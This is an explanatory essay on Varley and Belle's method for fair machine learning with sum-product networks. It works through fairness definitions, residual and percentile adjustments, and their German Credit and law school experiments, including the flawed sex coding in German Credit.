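# Vaishak Belle on fairness in machine learning with tractable probabilistic models

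## The problem Varley and Belle took on, and the model they used

Programs that learn from data can treat people worse because of a personal characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, which researchers call a protected attribute. Research on fairness in machine learning looks for ways to prevent this. Most of these programs are classifiers, which learn from past cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome in a new one, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Past cases often record human decisions, and a classifier that reproduces those decisions will also reproduce any prejudice behind them.

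Michael Varley and Vaishak Belle, of the University of Edinburgh, approached this problem with tractable probabilistic models, which allow exact marginal and conditional probabilities to be computed in time proportional to the model's size. Belle is a Reader in the School of Informatics and directs a lab that works on combining logic with machine learning, according to the university's *Dr Vaishak Belle* page. The two posted a preprint in May 2019, revised it in January 2020, and published it in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2021 as *Fairness in machine learning with tractable models*. Their main claim is that researchers can use one such model, the sum-product network (SPN), to find which columns of a dataset carry information about a protected attribute, and then to help remove that information before training a classifier. Varley and Belle present this as a first step. They call the paper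 "deliberately expository" in places, because they also wanted to introduce fairness research to people who work on tractable models, and they knew of no earlier work that used such models for this purpose.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not ensure fairness, because other columns, called proxy variables, can carry some of the same information. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a car insurer that sets its prices by predicted accident rate. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge them.

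Some simple algebra shows how deleting the protected attribute can make a model unfair. Let u be a driver's aggressiveness, let x measure the driver's taste for red cars, and let the protected attribute a be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that x = u + 2a and that the accident rate is y = 3u. Then u = x − 2a, so y = 3x − 6a. An insurer who fits a linear model to both x and a recovers this formula, and the term −6a cancels the effect of the group's extra liking for red. An insurer who drops a must put some positive weight on x, and members of the group, whose x is higher by 2 on average, then pay more for the same driving. So in this example the insurer needs the protected attribute to be fair. Varley and Belle's method relies on the same kind of subtraction, x − 2a.

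### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a classifier fair. *ProbLog4Fairness*, a 2026 conference paper by Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, still starts from the fact that there are many competing definitions, some of which contradict each other. Four definitions matter here. In the formulas below, y is the true outcome (1 if it is favourable, such as repaying a loan), ŷ is the classifier's prediction, a is the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and x is everything else on record about the person.

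**Fairness through unawareness** requires only that the classifier work without the protected attribute:

ŷ = f(x), where x does not contain a.

This definition rules out direct use of the attribute but still allows proxies. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because a dataset usually contains "redundant encodings", other features from which a classifier can infer the attribute. Varley and Belle keep the definition as the baseline that a better method should beat.

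**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1).

This formula omits the true outcome y, which gives rise to both of Hardt and colleagues' objections. A bank could lend to the most creditworthy 30% of men and a random 30% of women and still satisfy demographic parity. And if the groups repay at different rates, a classifier that predicted every case correctly would violate it. Varley and Belle add an example from criminal justice. Women make up less than a tenth of prisoners in the United Kingdom, so a system that had to predict future crime at equal rates for both sexes would penalise women. However, they note that many researchers prefer demographic parity when people who may have been biased assigned the training labels.

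**Equality of opportunity** brings the true outcome back in:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 1).

Equality of opportunity requires that, among people who would repay a loan, men and women have the same chance of getting one. A perfect classifier meets this requirement. The preprint gives a different formula under that name, P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, a), which conditions on the prediction. Belle's own copy of the journal version, dated January 2021, repeats this formula, as does *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023).

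Kusner and colleagues use "predictive parity" for the requirement that this other quantity be equal across groups. (Varley and Belle at one point use the phrase for demographic parity.) A classifier can satisfy equality of opportunity and still be far from predictive parity. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay, and that a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their sex. It approves 40 + 10 = 50 men and 16 + 16 = 32 women. Equality of opportunity holds, but 80% of the approved men repay, against 50% of the approved women, so predictive parity fails. When the groups differ in their true rates and the predictions are imperfect, a classifier cannot in general satisfy both requirements.

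Varley and Belle motivate their paper with a conflict of this kind in the public dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made false positive and false negative errors at different rates for black and white offenders. Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, replied that people with the same risk score reoffended equally often regardless of race. Both claims could be true at once because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending.

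Equality of opportunity also has a weakness, because it relies on the label y being accurate. If y records an arrest, and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, then y = 1 partly reflects where the police were. A classifier can treat the two groups equally with respect to such a label and still reproduce the bias in it.

**Counterfactual fairness**, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, compares each person with the same person under a different value of the attribute:

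P(ŷ(a←0) = 1 | x, a) = P(ŷ(a←1) = 1 | x, a), for every x and a.

Here ŷ(a←1) means the prediction that the person would have received had a been 1. Computing it requires a causal model, which consists of hidden background factors and an equation for each observed variable in terms of its causes. The red-car equations form such a model. For a member of the group with x = 5, the hidden factor is u = 5 − 2 = 3. Setting a to 0 and recomputing everything that a influences gives x = 3. A premium of 3x − 6a is 9 in both the actual and the imagined case, so it passes, while a premium of 2x drops from 10 to 6 and fails. Kusner and colleagues also prove that any predictor that uses only variables on which the attribute has no causal influence is counterfactually fair.

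All of this depends on having the right equations, which data alone rarely reveal. Sometimes it is unclear even what the imagined person would be like. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, relays a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application fails: if she were a man, would he be a pregnant man, or someone born male who had lived a different life? Researchers also dispute whether the definition differs much in effect from the group-level ones, and one paper on the question is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022).

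Varley and Belle consider counterfactual fairness arguably the best definition in theory, but they object to it on practical grounds. Kusner and colleagues had worked with two numerical inputs and assumed that the attribute shifts each by a constant amount. A real dataset may have dozens of columns, and nobody has said in advance which of them the attribute affects. Many columns also hold categories, such as region of residence, from which one cannot subtract a number. Varley and Belle wanted a model that could learn the dependencies from the data and then give the distribution of any column's values within each group.

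### Sum-product networks

Most probability models need a lot of computation to find the probability of a single value. Suppose a dataset has 31 yes-or-no columns and someone wants the probability that one of them is "yes". In principle, the answer is a sum over every combination of values in the other 30 columns, and there are more than a billion combinations. In *Sum-Product Networks*, Poon and Domingos (2012) designed the sum-product network (SPN) so that a short calculation gives this sum. SPNs now belong to a wider family of models called probabilistic circuits, the subject of *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*.

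An SPN represents a joint distribution as a network of additions and multiplications. Each leaf, at the bottom of the network, is a distribution over a single variable; for a yes-or-no variable x, one number such as P(x = 1) = 0.7 is enough. A product node multiplies the values of its branches, which treats them as independent, and no two of its branches may share a variable. A sum node takes a weighted average of its branches, with weights that add up to 1, and its branches must all cover the same variables. One can think of a sum node as a population made up of subpopulations, where each branch describes one subpopulation and the branch's weight is that subpopulation's share. Since any branch may itself be a sum or a product, a large network can compactly describe a very large number of overlapping subpopulations.

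The two rules about which variables go where make exact marginals fast to compute. To get P(a = 1) from a joint distribution over a and x, one adds P(a = 1, x = 0) and P(a = 1, x = 1). At a sum node, this addition can move down into each branch, because adding two weighted averages gives the same result as averaging the sums. At a product node, it moves into the single branch that contains x, because the other factors do not depend on x. When it reaches a leaf for x, the sum is P(x = 0) + P(x = 1) = 1. So the user sets every leaf of the unwanted variable to 1 and evaluates the network once, from the leaves to the root, in time proportional to the number of connections. A conditional probability takes two such passes and a division.

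Breaking the rules can produce a wrong answer. If one factor of a product is 1 only when x = 1, and another is 1 only when x = 0, the product is 0 for either value of x, but setting both leaves to 1 returns 1.

A small SPN, with one sum node over two product nodes, shows everything Varley and Belle need. Let a be the protected attribute, and x = 1 mean that a person owns a home. The first part of the mixture has weight 0.6, with P(a = 1) = 0.8 and P(x = 1) = 0.7. The second has weight 0.4, with P(a = 1) = 0.3 and P(x = 1) = 0.2. Each row of the table is one pass through the network.

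| Query | Part one | Part two | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(a = 1) | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 |
| P(a = 1, x = 1) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.336 + 0.024 = 0.36 |
| P(a = 0) | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40 |
| P(a = 0, x = 1) | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.084 + 0.056 = 0.14 |

Division then gives P(x = 1 | a = 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60 and P(x = 1 | a = 0) = 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35.

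Within either part, a and x are independent. The gap between 0.60 and 0.35 arises because home ownership is more common in part one and the two groups belong to the parts in different proportions. Someone with a = 1 comes from part one with probability 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, and someone with a = 0 with probability 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. In the same network, x is also a proxy for a. Among home owners, P(a = 1 | x = 1) = 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, and among the rest, P(a = 1 | x = 0) = 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48, so a classifier that is not given a still gets some information about it from x.

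Varley and Belle built the network from data by adapting LearnSPN, the algorithm that Gens and Domingos introduced in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). LearnSPN first uses a statistical test to look for groups of columns that are approximately independent of each other. If it finds them, it creates a product node with one branch for each group. Otherwise, it clusters the rows into sets of similar people and creates a sum node with one branch for each cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows. It then repeats the procedure on each smaller block of data until a block has only one column, which becomes a leaf.

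*Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (2019) classes most such procedures, including LearnSPN, as heuristics. So although the probabilities are exact for the network LearnSPN builds, that network can still misrepresent which columns depend on the protected attribute.

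## Removing a protected attribute's influence from the data

Varley and Belle first identify which columns of a dataset depend on the protected attribute. They subtract the expected value for the person's group from each of these columns and leave the other columns unchanged. They then train an ordinary classifier on the result.

### Sorting the columns

The sorting step reuses LearnSPN's test for dependence, the G-test. It compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the columns were independent. For columns x₁ and x₂ in a table of N people,

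G(x₁, x₂) = 2 Σ c(v₁, v₂) log [ N c(v₁, v₂) / (c(v₁) c(v₂)) ].

c(v₁, v₂) is the number of people with value v₁ in the first column and v₂ in the second, and c(v₁) and c(v₂) are the numbers of people with each value separately. The sum is over all pairs of values. (The preprint has a comma where the product in the denominator should be; *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) has the product.) If the columns are exactly independent in the data, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so G is 0.

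Take 1,000 people who match the example network of the previous section, where x = 1 means owning a home. Of the 600 people with a = 1, 360 own homes, and of the 400 with a = 0, 140 do. Under independence the numbers would be 300 and 200. So

G = 2 (360 log 1.2 + 240 log 0.8 + 140 log 0.7 + 260 log 1.3) ≈ 60.7.

Two independent yes-or-no columns would give a G above 15.1 only about once in 10,000 samples, so these two are clearly dependent.

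The algorithm links any two columns whose G exceeds a threshold. The groups are the connected components of this graph, so two columns belong together if a chain of links joins them, even if neither depends directly on the other (*A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications*, 2016). Columns outside the protected attribute's group count as "safe". The original LearnSPN clusters the rows before it looks for independent columns, according to *Sum-product networks: A survey* (2020). Varley and Belle instead split the columns first, so that this split applies to the whole population.

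They call these columns safe on causal grounds. Sex may influence salary, but salary cannot influence sex, so they conclude that sex does not affect a column that is independent of it. Kusner and colleagues had proved that a predictor built only on columns unaffected by sex is counterfactually fair. The conclusion usually holds, but it can fail when two influences cancel. If sex raises a column's values by 2 through one route and lowers them by 2 through another, the column is independent of sex even though it is causally downstream of it.

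A bigger gap comes from testing columns only in pairs. Suppose two columns record fair coin tosses, and the protected attribute is 1 exactly when the tosses differ. Either toss alone gives no information about the attribute or the other toss. Every pairwise test therefore shows independence, and both columns are treated as safe, even though together they determine the attribute. Real data will rarely contain such a clear case, but pairwise tests can miss weaker joint dependence for the same reason.

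The threshold matters too. Varley and Belle set it at 0.0001, presumably a significance level, following LearnSPN's inventors. A strict threshold makes sense because their encoded table had 93 columns, or 4,278 pairs. At the more usual level of 0.05, about 214 pairs would show a false link even if no two columns were related. That many links could connect almost every column to the protected attribute, directly or through other columns.

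But a strict threshold also lets real dependence through. For example, if a training set has 640 people, a third of them women, and a column reads "yes" for 55% of the men and 39% of the women, G is about 14.8, just under the limit. Unless some other column links it to sex, this column would go to the classifier as safe despite the gap of 16 percentage points. LearnSPN's users normally try several thresholds and keep the one that works best, but a threshold that gives a good model of the data may not protect anyone from discrimination.

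### Subtracting what the group predicts

For the dependent columns, Varley and Belle train a second SPN on the protected attribute's group of columns and query it for P(x | a). A numeric column then becomes a residual, the person's value minus the value expected for the person's group:

x̃ = x − E(x | a), where E(x | a) = Σ v P(x = v | a).

For categories, Varley and Belle instead turn each person's value into a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the person's category and 0 everywhere else, and subtract the probability of each category in the person's group. Suppose that 60% of a group own their homes, 30% rent and 10% live rent-free. A renter's vector (0, 1, 0) becomes (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). In a group where the shares are 35%, 50% and 15%, it becomes (−0.35, 0.5, −0.15). The middle number is smaller because renting is more common in the second group.

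In the example network, with home ownership as a single column, the adjustment gives these values:

| | a = 1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of x | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Adjusted value for an owner (x = 1) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Adjusted value for a non-owner (x = 0) | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Group average after adjustment | 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0 | 0.35 × 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.35 = 0 |

The group averages are now equal, as intended, but the four adjusted values are all different, so each one identifies the group it came from. Before the adjustment, home ownership was only a partial proxy for a, since a homeowner had a = 1 with probability 0.72. Now an adjusted value of 0.40 means that a = 1 for certain.

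Whether this does harm depends on the classifier. A linear model can only weight a column, and since the column's average is the same in both groups, no weight makes the groups' average scores differ. A model that can pick out separate ranges of values could favour people at 0.65 and −0.35 and so select exactly the people with a = 0. Varley and Belle warned of this, writing that with a flexible model such as a neural network the correction "may actually work to compromise fairness".

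They identified a second leak, through combinations of columns. The average product of two residuals within a group is the covariance of the two columns in that group, and the adjustment does not make these covariances equal across groups. If income and savings are more closely related among men than among women, a model that can use the product of the two columns still receives information about sex.

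Even with a linear model, equal average scores can still lead to unequal approval rates once a lender applies a cut-off. If the lender in the example approves everyone with an adjusted value above 0, it approves all the home owners, who make up 60% of the first group and 35% of the second, so the approval rates are the same as before the adjustment. If it raises the cut-off to 0.5, it approves 35% of the second group and nobody from the first. With dozens of columns in the score, the gaps between possible scores shrink and the approval rates should usually move closer together, but the method does not guarantee demographic parity in the decisions.

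### Adjusting before training or only at prediction

Varley and Belle tried two ways of using the adjusted data. In technique 1, the classifier uses adjusted data for both training and prediction. In technique 2, it uses adjusted data only for prediction and trains on centred data, which has the average over the whole population subtracted. Since half the people in the example own homes, centring changes x = 1 to 0.5 and x = 0 to −0.5, whatever a person's group. A classifier trained on these values cannot learn to infer the group from them.

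The drawback of technique 2 is that the classifier learns its weights from data in which some features still act as proxies for the protected attribute. In the red-car insurer example, x = u + 2a measures the taste for red cars and y = 3u is the accident rate. Suppose that aggressiveness u has variance 1 in both groups and that half of all drivers belong to the group with a = 1. Under technique 1, the residual is u minus its average, and a linear model finds the correct slope of 3. Under technique 2, the model trains on x, whose variance is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and its slope is 3 / 2 = 1.5. When the insurer applies this slope to the residuals, both groups pay the same on average, but an aggressive driver pays only half the extra premium that the accident rate would justify.

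### The German Credit experiment

Varley and Belle first tested the method on German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes and labels each customer a good or bad credit risk. Thirteen of the attributes are categorical, including the one they used for sex, their protected attribute. They set aside 200 customers at random as a final test set and divided the other 800 into five blocks of 160. In each of five rounds, or folds, they trained on four blocks and validated on the remaining one.

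The sorting step gave the same dependent group of columns in three of the five folds. In the fourth fold, the group had one extra column, and in the last it had several. Any two of these training sets share 480 of their 640 people, so replacing a quarter of the people could change whether a column was classed as safe.

Varley and Belle then trained logistic regression (a linear classifier), Gaussian naive Bayes (which treats the columns as independent within each class), and a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. They trained each classifier on four versions of the data: the raw data with sex, the raw data without sex (fairness through unawareness), and the data for techniques 1 and 2. The main fairness measure was disparate classification impact, the rate of "bad credit" predictions for women minus the rate for men. A second measure was the same difference in average predicted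 probabilities.

Accuracy fell only slightly, with logistic regression classifying 74.6% of the validation cases correctly without the sex column and 74.0% after adjustment. Varley and Belle compare this with earlier work by Zemel and colleagues on the same data, in which a fairness penalty during training reduced accuracy by more than three percentage points, but they note that the protected attribute there was age. Both techniques reduced the gap in average probabilities for all three classifiers. For a linear model, this nearly follows from the algebra, since the adjustment equalises the group averages.

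The gap in actual predictions changed less predictably. Under technique 1, it was 0.018 for logistic regression and 0.036 for the support vector machine, the latter only slightly below the gap for logistic regression with the sex column left out. Varley and Belle attribute the difference between the two classifiers to the leak through combinations of columns, which only the support vector machine's curved boundary can exploit. Technique 1 slightly widened the gap for naive Bayes. It did better than technique 2 with the other two classifiers, so Varley and Belle chose logistic regression with technique 1 for the final test. This combination classified 73% of the 200 people correctly, with a disparate classification impact of 0.019.

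German Credit contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, so a classifier that called everyone a good risk would be about 70% accurate and have an impact of exactly zero. The chosen model is about three percentage points more accurate than that.

The other comparison is with chance. Varley and Belle give the test result without a margin of error, but one can estimate it. If about 67 of the 200 people are women and the classifier labels a share p of all applicants as bad risks, the standard error of the gap is

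√[ p(1 − p)(1/67 + 1/133) ],

which is 0.060 for p = 0.2 and 0.069 for p = 0.3. A 95% interval around 0.019 therefore runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.15. A changed prediction for one woman would move the gap by 0.015, which is most of its value. The validation results draw on four times as many people, which halves the error to between 0.03 and 0.035, still more than the apparent improvement of about 0.02 over leaving sex out. Comparing two versions of the data on the same people is more precise than this, because many of the predictions will agree. Even so, the experiment is too small to establish how much the adjustment reduced the gap.

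### What the sex column actually records

A more serious problem is that the dataset has no separate column for sex, only one that combines sex with marital status. In a 2019 report, Ulrike Grömping of Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin traced the data to German-language sources and found that the documentation gave the wrong meanings for several codes. The UCI Machine Learning Repository released a corrected version, *South German Credit*, in November 2019. According to its notes, sex "cannot be recovered", because single men share a code with women who are or have been married.

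The older code table on the UCI Machine Learning Repository assigns every code to one sex. It lists the shared code as "female : divorced/separated/married", so researchers who followed it counted an unknown number of single men as women. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) derives 310 women and 690 men this way, of whom 109 (35.2%) and 191 (27.7%) defaulted. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the same rates for women and men. Varley and Belle describe the sample as about two-thirds male, with women 27% more likely to have a bad rating, which matches these counts (35.2 / 27.7 ≈ 1.27).

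The experiment therefore does not show that the method treats men and women more equally. It only demonstrates the method on a two-valued column of mixed meaning that has some relation to credit risk. The adjustment's arithmetic works just as well for such a column, so the result still has some value as a check that the procedure runs and loses little accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, calls experiments that extract sex from German Credit "noisy at best".

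The corrected notes also weaken the case for the chosen fairness measure. Varley and Belle measured departures from demographic parity because they took the label to be somebody's assessment of the applicant, which might be prejudiced. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the label records whether the customer complied with the credit contract. Because this is an observed outcome, equality of opportunity would have been a natural measure to report as well. Under the faulty coding, a classifier that predicted every outcome correctly would have a disparate classification impact of 0.352 − 0.277 = 0.075, about four times that of the chosen model.

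*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that one bank in southern Germany had already judged everyone in the data creditworthy and lent to them between 1973 and 1975, and that whoever assembled the sample deliberately included extra bad credits. This kind of selection can distort the dependence that the G-test looks for. For example, if the bank demanded more of women, the women in the data would have stronger finances than female applicants overall.

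The revised preprint is dated January 2020, some weeks after the corrected release. Many others have missed the correction for much longer. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still groups the codes into male and female, although corrected copies are now easy to find. R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}* describes one for the R programming language.

### Whether the method needed a sum-product network

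This experiment may not have needed an SPN. The sorting step uses only the G-test and the links between columns, and Varley and Belle explain that training an SPN was not their reason for running it. The second network had to supply E(x | a), the expected value of each column in each group. With a single two-valued protected attribute, averaging the column separately for women and men gives those values.

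A well-fitted SPN gives nearly the same answer, and where it differs it may be worse. Within each cluster of people, LearnSPN treats two columns as independent if the G-test finds no clear link, and it thereby discards any weak link that remains. Suppose that in part one of the example network the true rate of home ownership is 0.72 for people with a = 1 and 0.62 for people with a = 0. The network stores the combined rate, 0.70, for both. The true rates in the whole population are then

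- 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.616 for a = 1, where the network gives 0.60
- 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.326 for a = 0, where the network gives 0.35.

Subtracting the network's figures leaves group averages of 0.016 and −0.024, so a small difference between the groups remains. Subtracting plain group averages would have brought both to zero on the training data. LearnSPN also applies smoothing, which moves its estimated probabilities slightly away from the observed frequencies, and Varley and Belle sorted each continuous column into ten bins before training the network, which loses more detail. They did not include plain group averages among their four versions of the data. They also did not try dropping the dependent columns, an option they mention for categories but set aside because it might reduce accuracy too much. Without those two comparisons, one cannot attribute any of the results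 to the SPN.

The case for using an SPN is stronger when there are several protected attributes. N attributes with K values each have K^N combinations, so ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024, more than the 640 people in each training set. Plain averages fail when only one person has a given combination, because the average is that person's own value and subtracting it leaves zero in every column. An SPN can still give a sensible estimate because it draws on clusters that contain many similar people.

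Varley and Belle acknowledge that the number of queries also grows as K^N when the protected attributes all fall in one dependent group, but they expect little trouble if there are few protected attributes. The growth may matter less than it seems, since one needs to query only the combinations that occur in the data, and each query is fast. But they tested the method with only one protected attribute, and a plain average would have been enough in that case.

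## Giving people at the same percentile the same value

Subtracting a group's average moves everyone in the group by the same amount, so it does not change how spread out the group's values are. If one group's values are more spread out than another's, the adjustment can still be unfair to people far from the average. Varley and Belle therefore propose a second adjustment, "fairness through percentile equivalence", which gives the same adjusted value to people at the same percentile of their own group's distribution.

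### Why equal averages are not enough

Suppose a lender ranks ten applicants by salary. Five belong to group W, whose average salary is £34,000, and five to group V, whose average is £32,000.

| Place in own group | W's salary | V's salary | W minus average | V minus average | Percentile value, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 10 | −4 | −22 | 20 |
| Second lowest | 32 | 20 | −2 | −12 | 30 |
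| Middle | 34 | 30 | 0 | −2 | 34 |
| Second highest | 36 | 40 | 2 | 8 | 38 |
| Highest | 38 | 60 | 4 | 28 | 60 |

If the lender can make only two loans, they go to the applicants from V who earn 60 and 40. The same two applicants rank highest after subtracting the averages, and the one who earns 40 then leads W's highest earner by 4 instead of 2. V's lowest earner is 20 behind W's lowest earner before the adjustment and 18 behind after it.

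Varley and Belle make the same point with two smooth salary curves, where W again has the higher average and the smaller spread. A cautious lender who accepts only the top 10% of applicants already takes too many from V, and subtracting the averages makes this worse. Varley and Belle note that the pay gap between men and women in the UK differs somewhat from this example, because men have both the higher average and the larger spread.

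Dividing each residual by its group's standard deviation would equalise the spreads, but the shapes of the distributions would still differ. In the example, V's highest earner would score 1.63 and W's 1.41, because V has one salary far above the rest.

### The percentile mapping

Let F_a(x) be the share of group a with a value of at most x, and let F(x) be the same share for the whole population. The adjusted value x̃ is the one that satisfies

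F(x̃) = F_a(x), or x̃ = F⁻¹(F_a(x)).

In the example, the pooled salaries are 10, 20, 30, 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40 and 60. The lowest earner in each group is at the one-fifth mark of that group. One fifth of the pooled salaries are 20 or less, so both of these people get 20. The remaining pairs, in order of salary, get 30, 34, 38 and 60.

W's highest earner gains most, moving from 38 to 60, while W's lowest earner drops from 30 to 20. In V, the three lowest earners gain 10, 10 and 4, the second highest loses 2, and the highest stays at 60. The lender's two loans now go to one person from each group. (The gains exceed the losses only because the groups are so small. In large groups, the average adjusted value would match the pooled average.)

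For a single numeric column, this removes the information about group membership that residuals left behind. Both groups have the same adjusted values in the same proportions, so even a very flexible classifier cannot infer the group from that column. But the mapping needs a column with many ordered values. If 60% of one group and 35% of another own their homes, giving both groups the pooled rate of 50% would require recording a sixth of the first group's owners as non-owners and about 23% of the second group's non-owners as owners, presumably at random. Varley and Belle apply percentile equivalence only to numeric columns, so it could not have replaced the residual adjustment for the categories in German Credit.

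### The law school experiment

Varley and Belle tested the idea on the records of 21,790 US law students, a dataset that Kusner and colleagues had also used. The task was to predict a student's first-year grade average from an earlier grade average and a score on the law school admission test. The protected attribute separated Black and Hispanic students from White and East Asian students.

Black and Hispanic students had an earlier grade average of 2.89, with a standard deviation of 0.426, compared with 3.26 and 0.401 for the other students. Their mean admission score was 29.3, compared with 37.5. The paper gives the standard deviations of the admission scores as 37.5 and 4.9, but the 37.5 looks like a misprint because it is identical to the other group's mean, and Varley and Belle describe the difference in spread as small.

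They found each student's percentile by counting how many members of the group had the same or a lower score. This step therefore did not use an SPN, although one could in principle help with small groups here too.

They then fitted one linear regression to the percentile-adjusted data and another to data from which they had subtracted group averages, as Kusner and colleagues had done. The two models had almost the same overall error, and both slightly underestimated the grades of Black and Hispanic students. For those in the bottom quarter of their group, the percentile model's underestimates were about a fifth smaller on average. On the final test set, the percentile model had a mean squared error of 0.818, and its average predictions for the two groups differed by only 0.00023.

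The tiny gap is weak evidence for percentile equivalence in particular, because subtracting the averages also gives a linear model equal average predictions for the two groups. The error, 0.818, is in line with earlier results. Its square root is 0.904, and Kusner and colleagues report 0.894 for a model that leaves out race and sex and 0.918 for one that subtracts averages. The comparison is only rough, because they protected sex as well as race.

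The method also has little to correct in these data. If earlier grades follow a bell curve in each group, a student at the tenth percentile is 0.55 grade points below the average in one group and 0.51 below it in the other. Subtracting each group's average leaves these two students only about 0.03 grade points apart.

The reported underestimation is harder to explain. A linear regression's average prediction equals the average grade in its training data, so if both groups get the same average prediction, the model must overestimate the group with the lower grades. It could underestimate Black and Hispanic students on average only if they earned higher first-year grades than the other students, which would be surprising given their lower admission scores. Varley and Belle's table of group statistics does not include first-year grades, so it is unclear what the improvement of a fifth means.

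### An earlier version of the idea

Varley and Belle say in a footnote that they developed percentile equivalence independently and then learned of similar work by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They leave a comparison to future research.

Feldman and colleagues started from US employment law, in which a practice has "disparate impact" if it produces very different outcomes for different groups, even unintentionally. Their repair also gives people at the same percentile of their groups the same value, but that value is the median of the groups' values at that percentile, which for two groups is the midpoint. In the salary example, both groups would get 20, 26, 32, 38 and 49. The difference matters most when one group is much larger. The pooled distribution that Varley and Belle use then resembles the larger group's, so the smaller group's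 values change most, whereas the midpoint gives both groups equal weight.

Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves each value only some of the way. A half repair would raise W's highest earner from 38 to 43.5 and lower V's from 60 to 54.5. They introduced this option because a full repair can make predictions less accurate, and the loss in accuracy varied in their experiments. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of people classified correctly in each of the two outcome classes, so guessing scores 50%. On a dataset of 48,842 people's incomes, with gender protected, a full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with age protected, it fell from about 72% to 50%.

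That second result is a reason for caution about percentile equivalence, since Varley and Belle's residual adjustment lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point on the same dataset. However, the two experiments protected different attributes, and Feldman and colleagues discarded all categories without a natural order. A direct comparison on German Credit would have been informative.

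### Differences in how columns go together

Like the residual adjustment, both percentile methods leave the relationships between columns different across groups. This can lead to unequal decisions even with a simple linear score. Suppose a lender adds up two adjusted columns, income and savings, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. If their correlation is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the variance of the total is 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 in the first group and 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 in the second. If the totals follow a bell curve and the lender approves those above 2.5, it accepts about 9.4% of the first group and 5.3% of the second.

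Feldman and colleagues describe a test that can detect such differences. The test is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the adjusted columns and check whether it does better than chance. Varley and Belle did not report a test like this.

Another option is to match people on several columns at once instead of one column at a time. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) does this for the law school data, using the admission score and earlier grades together to match students in one racial group with counterparts in the other. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. For a single numeric column, this means matching percentiles, so the approach extends percentile equivalence to several columns.

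Another approach is to adjust the model's final prediction, which makes the relationships between the inputs less important. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) does this for Black and White students in the law school data. The method's typical error was 1.054, compared with 1.086 for a predictor from Kusner and colleagues that uses only an estimate of each student's hidden knowledge. Its unfairness score was 0.009, compared with 0.088 for another method of similar accuracy. The fairness guarantee still depends on having the right causal model.

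### Legal limits on group-based adjustment

Percentile equivalence requires the decision-maker to know each applicant's protected attribute, because the same salary gets a different adjusted value in each group. The US Employment Service once scored a job test similarly. It converted results on the General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within three groups (black, Hispanic and other) and referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both be at the 70th percentile and would then rank equally for referral.

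The National Academies committee that reviewed the practice favoured keeping some form of score adjustment, mainly because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its errors fell more heavily on the lower-scoring group. In a study of 136 carpenters, an unadjusted pass mark would have rejected 50% of the good black workers but only 15% of the good white workers, so the test failed equality of opportunity. It also failed predictive parity, though in the opposite direction, since 38% of the black carpenters who passed were poor workers, compared with 13% of the white carpenters who passed. The committee worried that employers who saw only percentiles would assume that equal percentiles meant equal raw scores and equal expected performance. Other critics considered the practice intentional racial discrimination.

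A law Congress passed in 1991 forbids employers and others who select or refer candidates to "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). An employer who applied percentile equivalence to applicants' test scores would appear to break this law. The provision does not cover loans or university admissions, Varley and Belle's two examples, although other laws may.

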